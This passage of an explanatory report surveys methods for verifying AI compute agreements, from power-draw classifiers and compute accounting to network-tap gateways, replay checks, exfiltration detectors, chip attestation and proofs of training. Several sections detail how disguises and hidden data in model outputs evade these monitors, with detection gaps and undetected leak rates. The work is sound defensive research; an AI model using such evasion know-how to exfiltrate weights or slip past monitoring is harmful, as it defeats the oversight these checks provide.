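For disguise D, the researchers added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an update. This raised the better classifier's detection rate to between 98 and 100 percent. The disguises would also lengthen a training run that normally takes 90 days to between 125 and 293 days, which gives the Verifier more time to find it.

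Readings from a probe are harder to fake than self-reported ones, but a probe is harder to install. Installing it requires physical access to the hardware, the probe needs protection from tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously. Baker and colleagues point out that measuring every chip separately might mean redesigning the servers to fit thousands of sensors. Detailed power traces can also reveal a model's design, which the Prover will want to keep secret.

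The two methods can reinforce each other. Rahman and Tajdari also measured one desktop computer's power use at the wall socket. During ordinary AI work, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts on top of the chip's own reading. Some disguises raised this to 180 to 230 watts because they kept the computer's other processor busy.

Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy figure may not hold for real services. They tested a single chip and recorded inference only while it read prompts, whereas a chatbot also generates answers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later applied two classifiers they had published to new recordings from the same type of chip. One labelled all of the ordinary prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of it but completely missed one of the disguised training runs. Kimpson's recording equipment differed somewhat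 from Gargiulo and Kulp's, which may explain part of the failure.

### One meter for a whole data centre

A meter on the main supply would be much simpler than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea in a simulation where one large job took 90 percent of the power available for AI work and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to tell from five minutes of readings whether the large job was training or inference.

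The detector looks for the rhythm of about one beat per second, but in practice this rhythm drifts, for example when one chip overheats and all the others have to wait for it. A simple test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at every level of drift they tested.

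The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Ordinary electricity meters are far too slow. Smart meters at American businesses record every 15 minutes or every hour, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). Parshall finds that faster meters make the rhythm recognisable even further up the power grid.

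Only one of the eight disguises tested seriously weakened the detector. The strongest form of that disguise hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. But training a leading model takes weeks or months, so the Verifier can combine evidence from many recordings.

The researchers compared each recording with 5,000 simulated recordings of innocent work and calculated the share *p* of the simulations that looked at least as much like training as the recording did. They gave each recording a score of 1/(2√*p*) and multiplied the scores together over the day. A recording that looks more like training than 99 percent of innocent ones scores 5, while a typical innocent one scores about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000, which takes five scores of 5 in a row. The chance of a false alarm stays below about 0.1 percent, however long the Verifier watches, provided that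 false alarms in different recordings are independent.

With this method, the detector caught 44 percent of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. The disguise did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In a test on a very small model, disguised training needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

These results show only that the method could work. The training part of the simulation rests on published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measured power data. The detector also recognises only a rhythm, which work other than training can produce too. Processing a large batch of documents may repeat at regular intervals, and on one chip the researchers measured a slow oscillation caused by the chip's own power management. Equipment that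 smooths a data centre's power use to protect the grid could hide the rhythm altogether, unless the Verifier placed its meter between that equipment and the chips.

### How many alarms are real

As in the search for hidden data centres, most alarms can be false if violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training in the baseline test and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If these rates held for whole jobs, and a site licensed only for inference ran 1,000 jobs, 10 of them secretly training, the classifier would raise about 10 correct alarms and 30 false ones.

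| | Jobs | Flagged as training | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | about 10 | about 0 |
| Other work | 990 | about 30 | about 960 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 40 | about 960 |

Only one alarm in four is real. If the site were entirely honest, the Verifier would still get about 31 alarms.

A second test that uses a different kind of evidence would help more than repeating the first, because a job that resembles training once will probably do so again. If the second test had the same error rates but its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag only about one innocent job and nearly all the training jobs, so about nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. The Verifier could also make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the disguised training.

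### When training consists mostly of inference

Classifiers depend on training and inference remaining different, but developers now use reinforcement learning, a kind of training that mixes the two. The model first runs inference to write many answers to a problem. A program then scores the answers, and the developer's software updates the weights to make good ones more likely.

This part takes up most of the time in most published measurements. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) puts its share at 65 to 72 percent. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier figures of about 70 to over 90 percent and reports 49 to 58 percent for its own smaller runs.

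Reinforcement learning can also make up most of a project's computation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a paper on a Cantonese language model, reports that it took 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for all the other training stages together. These figures exclude the original training of the existing model that the project started from. For the smaller of the project's two models, a typical step in the longer stage lasted 462 seconds, of which generating answers took 373. A five-minute recording could therefore capture only inference, even if nobody was trying to hide the training.

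Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among the ordinary training they recorded. Each of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings contained at least one complete update, whereas a random five seconds of reinforcement learning often would not. Longer observation should help, because reinforcement learning still has to update the model. But Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary" as the two become more alike.

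### Checking for undeclared work

The Verifier can avoid this problem by checking whether the chips are doing the work that the Prover declared. Kimpson tested this approach on one H200. The Verifier records the power supply while the chip does each kind of declared work, and a detector then flags anything that looks different. The detector needs no examples of training or of disguises.

On the test day, Kimpson hid periods of training lasting five seconds to four minutes within declared inference. The detector found all 188 periods that counted, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate during real inference could be much higher. The model was also tiny by current standards, and the test did not include the disguise that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp.

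The detector depends on an accurate reference recording. If the recording leaves out a kind of declared work, the detector usually raises constant alarms, and the Verifier notices the mistake. But if the Prover has corrupted the recording, the detector may miss hidden training. In one test with a faulty reference, it missed all 188 periods of hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that the Verifier supervise the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still works. The recordings should also cover several days, because a detector using a single day's reference wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

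An alarm from this detector means only that the work was undeclared. The detector went off almost constantly during harmless calculations unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is the comparison, already mentioned, between the computation that a site could have done and the work it declared. The Verifier estimates the site's capacity as follows:

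capacity = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second. For Nvidia's H100 it is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in AI work. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful work. It is below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations per second, the same speed as in the earlier examples. At that speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

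With declared work of 2.8 × 10²⁵, only 0.3 × 10²⁵ remained unexplained. The Verifier can count the chips and the hours fairly precisely, but utilisation is harder to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, with about 50 percent common in training. If the chips in this example ran at 50 percent, their capacity was 3.9 × 10²⁵, which leaves about 1.1 × 10²⁵ unexplained. That would be enough for a training run about eleven times the strictest proposed limit of 10²⁴.

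A cautious Verifier would therefore assume high utilisation, but this can make honest developers look guilty. If the Verifier assumes 50 percent and a developer's code achieves only 40 percent, a fifth of the site's capacity seems to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar sites achieve in practice. The Verifier could also help the developer make its code more efficient.

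Energy use is an imprecise measure of computation, because the same amount of energy can correspond to very different numbers of operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues tested the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and found that the energy per operation varied by a factor of 25, mainly because of the number format. The chip's peak speed also depends on the format, ranging from 19.5 trillion to 624 trillion operations per second.

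They then calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss, even if the Verifier had confirmed the declared work and its number format. The hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared jobs leave free, and its energy has to fit within the Verifier's uncertainty about how much energy those jobs needed. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the most work the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. In a demonstration, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity.

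If the 0.41 figure also held for the 10,000 chips in the example, which nobody has tested, the hidden work could reach 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the site's entire estimated useful output. Under the most favourable conditions, which include assumptions about what kind of work a cheat would hide, the limit fell to 0.059, or about 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The largest improvement, from 1.16 to 0.34, came from assuming that the Verifier could rerun the declared work on its own chips and measure the energy used. But the comparison is fair only if the Verifier knows the clock speed the Prover's chips ran at, and no method of establishing that is ready for use. If the Verifier doesn't know it, the limit stays at about 1.

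## Recording a data centre's traffic and re-running samples

A replay check tests the Prover's declared work more directly than power readings do. The Verifier has a sample of that work re-run and compares the results with the original ones. This requires a trustworthy record of the work, but such records contain trade secrets and customers' conversations, which the Prover won't want to hand over.

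*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes using network taps, devices that copy or hash the traffic on a cable, to hash everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The Verifier would store only the hashes. It would later challenge some of them, and the Prover would have to supply the original data to a neutral verification facility, a data centre that both parties secure so that they can test secret data there without either side seeing the other's. Computers in the facility would replay the work and check whether it complied with the rule.

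The design builds on earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" of Harack and colleagues. It is a specification, not a tested device. The researchers simulated part of it in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other teams have built devices that do parts of the job at full speed, but nobody has shown that the whole design works.

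### At the gateway

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question and gets an answer of 120 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question reaches the data centre encrypted, and a server at the edge decrypts it. The proposed gateway sits just behind this server, where it can hash the readable text before the internal network carries the question to the chips. The answer leaves by the same route. Every other connection between the chips and the outside world must also pass through a gateway, so a large site would probably need several.

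The gateway first removes places where the Prover could hide a message. Each packet carries technical fields besides its content, and the sender can freely choose some of their values. The gateway overwrites those values with random numbers and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule. To prevent either side from controlling the random numbers, each side's device commits to its own number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

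A processor then hashes the content, many packets at a time. If each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, the first hash covers all 120 tokens of the customer's answer and the first 30 of the next answer. If that next answer has 70 tokens, the other 40 go into the second hash. The Prover records which answers went into which hash, so if the Verifier challenges the first hash, the Prover knows it has to produce both conversations.

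The hashes travel to the Verifier along a separate optical fibre. The design uses optical splitters, simple glass components that divide a beam of light in two, to let both sides check what is sent. One splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything sent to the Verifier, which the Prover can compare with hashes it computes itself to confirm that the Verifier's equipment is sending only hashes. The hashes also pass through a device of the Prover's that evens out their timing, to prevent the Verifier's processor from using the timing to send other information. A second splitter after that device lets the Verifier's processor check that the Prover has not altered the hashes.

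Each side can therefore watch the other's device but cannot interfere with it, and the two sides do not have to agree on a chip that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the main strength of the design, because no single method can assure a government that a rival has not tampered with a chip during its design or manufacture.

### Storage and cost

The researchers estimated storage needs for a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. They assumed the most wasteful case, in which every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting and gets its own hash. Each year, the Verifier would then have to store 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the Prover 1,260 petabytes of original packets. At early 2026 prices, the Prover's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the researchers put at less than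 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

Real needs should be far lower. If each hash covered 100 packets, the Verifier's share would fall to 2 petabytes. Hashing longer stretches of text also protects the Prover, because the model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, which makes a single token easy to guess from its hash. But the facility would then have to replay more work for each challenge.

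A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. The researchers give no comparable figure for equipping and guarding a full-sized data centre. Cankaya's working draft on the whole system, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets a target for the system's cost of less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. The target is a judgement about what governments and companies would accept, not an estimate of what the system would cost.

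### How many records to challenge

The Verifier does not have to replay everything. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records is false, for instance because an undeclared model wrote those answers. As when nuclear inspectors measure a random sample of containers, *k* random challenges all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

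If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 challenges work as well for a trillion records as for a million.

| Share of records that are false | Chance of detection with 3,200 challenges | With 32,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 96% | over 99.9% |
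| 0.01% | 27% | 96% |
| 0.001% | 3% | 27% |

The formula assumes that once the Prover has committed to all the records, it can't predict or influence which ones the Verifier will pick. It also assumes that the hashes cover all the traffic, since the Verifier can't challenge a record that never passed through the gateway.

The example also assumes that a replay always gives the right result. If replays detected only half of the false records, the 96 percent would fall to 80 percent. If replays wrongly failed 1 percent of honest records, 3,200 challenges to an entirely honest Prover would produce about 32 false alarms.

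Random challenges are also unlikely to catch rare violations, however serious. If one request in a billion asked for help with a forbidden weapon, 3,200 challenges would have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of including such a request.

Replaying the samples takes little computation. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) calculated how much computation is needed for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and conversations that average 6,000 tokens. Replaying 3,200 such conversations takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 chip running at the speed assumed in earlier examples, 400 trillion operations per second, would finish in under three hours.

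### Inside the verification facility

When the Verifier challenges the hash that covers the customer's answer, the Prover sends the original conversations to the facility, along with the declared model and settings. A computer there hashes the data again. If the result matches the stored hash, these are the packets that passed the gateway. The match does not show that the declared model wrote the answer, so the facility also has to re-run the computation.

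Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes two machines for re-running samples. The first is a copy of the Prover's own system. A tap gives it only the inputs, so it can't simply repeat the outputs the Prover declared, and then compares its outputs with the declared ones. The second belongs to the Verifier and makes a less exact comparison, in case the Prover has tampered with the first.

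If the replay confirms the record, the facility can test the content against the rule. A program might check whether the model is on an approved list, or whether the conversation shows a forbidden use. Only a result in a format both sides have agreed on, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", leaves the facility.

The facility is less developed than the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues leave it out of their specification and assume a separate cluster. The system overview describes an environment with no connection to outside networks, in which several computers from different makers repeat each calculation and check one another's results. It also requires that confidential data never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form, which would mean building the facility on the Prover's premises.

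### Why replays give different numbers

Running the same model on the same question can give slightly different numbers, even if nobody has cheated. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

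An AI chip splits long sums into parts and adds the parts in an order that depends on the chip type, the software version and the number of requests it is processing at once. Different orders give very slightly different totals, which can change which token comes next, and once one token differs, the rest of the answer usually does too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a large model the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different outputs.

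Chatbots normally add randomness to vary their answers. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines all the random numbers after it. If the Prover records the seed, the Verifier can reproduce the same noise, and any remaining differences between the re-run and the record come from rounding or a false record.

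### Tolerance scores

The DiFR method measures how far each declared token is from the one the Verifier would have picked. In this invented example, the Verifier has computed scores for three candidate next tokens and added the noise from the recorded seed.

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 |
| dog | 4.60 | 0.59 | 5.19 |
| car | 2.50 | −0.30 | 2.20 |

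The Verifier would pick "cat". If the Prover's answer also has "cat", the difference is 0. If it has "dog", the difference is 5.20 − 5.19 = 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "car", the difference is 3.00, which is much harder to explain. The Verifier averages these differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs normally produce.

The Verifier feeds the model the question and the whole declared answer, then checks which token the model would have picked next at each position. This prevents one changed token from affecting all the later ones, as it could if the model wrote a new answer. It is also typically three to five times as fast as writing the answer.

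Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest runs and the replay. The researchers also introduced errors, such as using a compressed version of the model, and measured how many tokens the method needed to detect them with false alarms limited to 1 percent. For the two smaller models, it detected large errors, such as heavy compression or a wrong seed, after 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler errors typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

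The largest model was harder to check when the honest runs came from different types of chip. The method still found large errors within a few thousand tokens, but its standard scoring missed the two smallest errors. It found them when the Verifier used the same chips and software as the Prover, and other ways of combining the scores also helped. One common software package, used correctly, gave results that differed from the replay about as much as one of the deliberate errors. The Verifier therefore has to decide in advance which differences to accept as honest.

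Using the seed makes the test harder to fool. A simpler test, which checks only how likely the model was to produce each token, did little better than chance after the researchers adjusted one setting to defeat it, but DiFR remained accurate.

However, the number of tokens it needs is a problem for random challenges. The sampling formula requires a verdict on each record, and a 120-token answer is often too short for one. Pooling many answers helps if they all came from the wrong model, but if only one in a thousand did, the honest answers mask it. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers. It detected heavy compression from as few as two tokens, but the Prover has to record extra data while the model runs, and the comparison cannot show that the model chose those tokens.

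Both versions need the model's weights, so for secret models the replay must run somewhere the Prover trusts. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

### Data hidden in answers

Because every tolerance leaves some room for deception, a Prover could use slight deviations in ordinary-looking answers to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, or even a whole model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk for a company whose servers a thief has taken over. In the paper's scheme, a secure log stores every question, answer and seed, and an isolated server replays a random selection that the thief cannot predict.

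In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the scheme limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in its summary but as 0.01 percent in the main text.

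A Prover can leak more data from a larger service because it has more answers to hide data in. Cankaya and colleagues applied the same result to a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity. If the Prover hid data in every answer, it could still leak about 40 megabits per second unnoticed, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They call this by far the largest remaining gap in the gateway design. They estimate that a Prover could leak only about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures.

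### A test that runs after every response

A cheater might deviate so little in each answer that none looks suspicious on its own. The Verifier can combine weak evidence from many answers, but repeating an ordinary statistical test will eventually raise a false alarm on honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a test that the Verifier can check after every response, indefinitely, with less than a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

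Between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one mismatched token, so counting mismatches alone would not work. The test therefore measures how close the totals of the two leading tokens were. Rounding probably caused the mismatch if the totals were almost equal, as with "cat" and "dog", but is a less likely explanation if the gap was wide.

The Verifier first measures how often honest responses contain mismatches at seven different gap widths, then keeps an evidence score for each width, starting at 1. A score rises when mismatches occur more often than in honest traffic and falls when responses contain none. The Verifier raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever triggers an alarm is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent, and the researchers allow another 0.5 percent for errors in measuring the honest rates.

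The test was run on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses for each kind of attack. It caught every attacker who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It raised no false alarms on honest streams.

Attackers who knew the seed were much harder to catch. This case matters more for a treaty, because a Prover that runs the data centre would normally know its own seeds. The table shows how many of these attacks the test detected within 250 responses. Detection was more likely when the attacker hid more data, but with two of the models the test missed almost all attacks at every rate tested.

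| Model | About 0.01 hidden bits per token | About 0.02–0.03 bits | About 0.03–0.05 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. They produced more honest mismatches with wide gaps, which made dishonest ones harder to pick out. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. But most leading models are of this type, so the result matters for any agreement that covers them.

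At the highest rate that went undetected, 0.03 bits per token, an attacker could send a terabyte out of the data centre with 200,000 chips in about eight days. This assumes the attack would stay hidden over many more than 250 responses, which nobody has tested. A small secret, such as a password, would need only a few responses.

The researchers also compared their test with the scoring rule of Rinberg and colleagues. When set to sound an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, the older rule missed every attacker without the seed and flagged at least 98 percent of the honest streams. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine results from many tokens, but it shows that a good score for single tokens is not enough to make a usable alarm. The new test's guarantee holds only if the questions, the model and the software resemble those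 used to measure the honest rates. After a software update, the Verifier may have to measure those rates again.

### Exact replay

If a replay could match the original in every bit, there would be no tolerance to exploit. Cankaya found that this is often possible without slowing the chips down, provided that the Prover records five facts:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights of the model;
- how the Prover divided the work among chips;
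- the software versions;
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

With these fixed, repeated runs on Nvidia chips gave identical results for most of the models tested. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the Verifier would not need the Prover's hardware. For one part of a model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. The program is slow, but Cankaya estimates that 3,200 replays a day would need only tens of ordinary processors.

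With exact replay, rounding errors can also serve as evidence that a Prover has misreported its equipment or run extra requests, because the errors depend on the chip and software. Exact replay solves the problem of short answers too, because a verifier can check each record on its own for an exact match.

Cankaya tested only inference on Nvidia chips. The program that imitates the chips does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although repeated runs of several such models on real chips matched. Training is harder to reproduce because its software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can avoid this, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its software gives repeatable results with little loss of speed.

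### What the gateway cannot record

The gateway records only what crosses the data centre's boundary. A training run could go on inside for weeks without sending anything out, and the Verifier would then have nothing to challenge. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results from leaving and suggest further taps on the cables between chips, but they have not yet described these taps in detail.

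Replays can still help expose hidden work indirectly. In compute accounting, a Prover could cover up a secret training run by declaring inference that never took place. If the Verifier replays a random sample of the declared work, it becomes risky for the Prover to invent a large amount of it. The Verifier would still have to estimate how efficiently the chips ran, and that estimate would be uncertain.

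The design also depends on guards and inspectors, because a single unmonitored cable or radio link would defeat it. The system overview calls for continuous monitoring of four things:

- who enters and leaves the data centre, and which devices they touch;
- radio signals and sound from the servers;
- the cables of the taps and sensors;
- the outer perimeter.

The sensors would send the Verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen splitters and other simple components, but both sides would still distrust any chip they had not made themselves.

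Cankaya points out that a failed check would not prove cheating, because a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory can also stop a hash from matching. The agreement would soon collapse if the Verifier treated every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat blame malfunctions. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure typical error rates in advance and agree on a procedure in which the Prover discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear.

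### First trials on hardware

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is creating a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It announced the pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, shortly after leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. The announcement gives no detection rates, costs or completion date. The firm is also working on tap design, packet hashing and ways to confirm that a computer's memory is empty.

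A rack is a sensible size for a first trial. Cankaya and colleagues think one inference server, one gateway and one verification server would represent most of a full system, because a larger site would mostly need more of the same equipment. But guarding one rack is a poor test of keeping a site with 100,000 chips physically sealed.

Amodo also reports on a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, which has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

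## Security features in chips and cryptographic proofs of training

A gateway at the edge of a data centre misses a training run that sends nothing out. The AI chips still carry out every step of that run, so a trustworthy record made on the chips would capture it. Some recent chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running. Cryptographers are also working on mathematical proofs that the Prover did a computation correctly, which would hold even if the Verifier distrusted the chip.

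### Attestation step by step

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running. Ansari considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant example for AI rules, because the feature is on the AI chip itself. The general procedure has five steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the secret key can produce one.
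2. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. The chip does not load altered firmware.
3. The machine hashes each further piece of software as it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. The Verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements.
5. The Verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurements with the hashes of approved software.

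The random number shows that the statement is not a copy of an earlier one. If the Prover has changed even one line of an approved training program, the hash no longer matches, and the Prover can't forge a statement with the approved hash without the chip's secret key. The Verifier needs statements from more than one component, because a training program also runs partly on the server's main processor.

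A valid attestation proves which code ran, but not that the code complies with the rule. An approved training program has the same hash whether it processes permitted or forbidden data. The Verifier therefore needs hashes of the data, and somebody has to examine the code. Baker and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved. Even when the Verifier trusts a chip's system software, it needs a way to determine what code a job contains, and where the model and data are, if the Prover tries to disguise them.

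### Confidential computing

Confidential computing hides data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. Together with attestation, it would let a Prover's secret model and a Verifier's secret tests run on one machine, using code that both parties had reviewed. Harack and colleagues point out that only the neutral verification facility strictly needs confidential computing. The Prover's own data centre could therefore use chips without it if something else, such as a gateway, supplied the commitments.

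Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the chip. A job that does a lot of calculation on each piece of data therefore slows down little, while one that constantly moves data, such as a large training run, slows down more. According to earlier work cited by Ansari, Nvidia's feature did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, though the company had suggested that its next generation would.

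Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken such protections. Companies developed them mainly to protect cloud customers' data, and generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as outside their scope. But under a treaty, the Prover would own the building and could spend months alone with the machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

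Ansari thinks chips don't need absolute security if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can later find, as it does with the seals on nuclear containers. A state laboratory could alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one would be too expensive to be plausible.

The Verifier also has to trust the company that made the chip and holds the master keys. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation only moves trust to this company, its firmware and its defences against leaks. This objection is serious for a Chinese inspector examining American chips, or the reverse, even without any fear of secret functions. The owner may also have to replace the chips if cryptographers find a weakness in a method built into the hardware.

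Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy reflects these doubts. It rates attestation based on features already on sale as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It rates attestation that could withstand a state with physical access as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

### Training records

Attestation describes the software on a chip at one moment. A rule may instead concern how a developer trained a model, for example by requiring that it used only declared data. Jia and colleagues proposed a method for checking this called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between saves. To check a segment by replay, the Verifier loads the weights saved at its start, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the weights saved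 at its end.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to regulation. Firmware on the chips would save the weights from time to time, hash them and send the hashes to a server that the Verifier trusted. Inspectors would later sample chips and check that the chips' logs fitted into a declared training run. The re-runs would take place on a neutral cluster that both parties trusted.

Choi and colleagues added another test in the same year. A model fits data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If the weights saved right after a training segment do not fit that segment's declared data unusually well, the model probably trained on something else.

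Saving the weights more often reduces how much training the Verifier must repeat, but it takes more storage. Each saved copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Suppose the developer saves 1,000 copies, and 1 percent of the segments between them are false. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one, the Verifier must replay about 260 segments, and so repeat about a quarter of the training. With 100,000 copies, replaying 300 segments gives the same chance and repeats only 0.3 percent of the training.

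The finer record takes up 81 petabytes instead of 0.8. At the hard-drive prices that Cankaya and colleagues used for their gateway, this would cost roughly €1.4 million, which is little beside a training run that costs $100 million. (The training software also keeps running averages that a replay needs, and these can take up several times as much space as the weights.)

Rounding differences affect these replays too, and build up from step to step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. For one common way of splitting larger models among chips, they found that the available settings cut the speed at which the chips exchange data by 64 to 89 percent. They propose new software for this case but have not yet shown that it works.

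A training record is also useful only if the Prover cannot make a false record look right. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests that recognise code and data designed to deceive a partial re-run. Ansari therefore places proofs of training in the "requires R&D" class. Even a flawless record covers only the declared run, so the Verifier still needs compute accounting to look for undeclared runs.

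### How a zero-knowledge proof works

All these replays require someone to handle the Prover's weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, because it shows that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs.

A calculation can be checked without repeating it or seeing it. Checking without repeating is possible because AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices, and checking such a product takes much less computation than producing it. Suppose the Prover states that A × B = C. The Verifier picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and works out A × (B × *r*) and C × *r*. If C is right, the two results agree.

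For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and let *r* be (1, 1). The correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). B × *r* is (11, 15), and A × (11, 15) is (41, 93), which matches C × *r*. If the Prover had written 51 instead of 50, C × *r* would be (41, 94), and the Verifier would notice. A wrong product can pass by luck, but the chance is negligible if the Verifier draws *r* from a large enough range of numbers.

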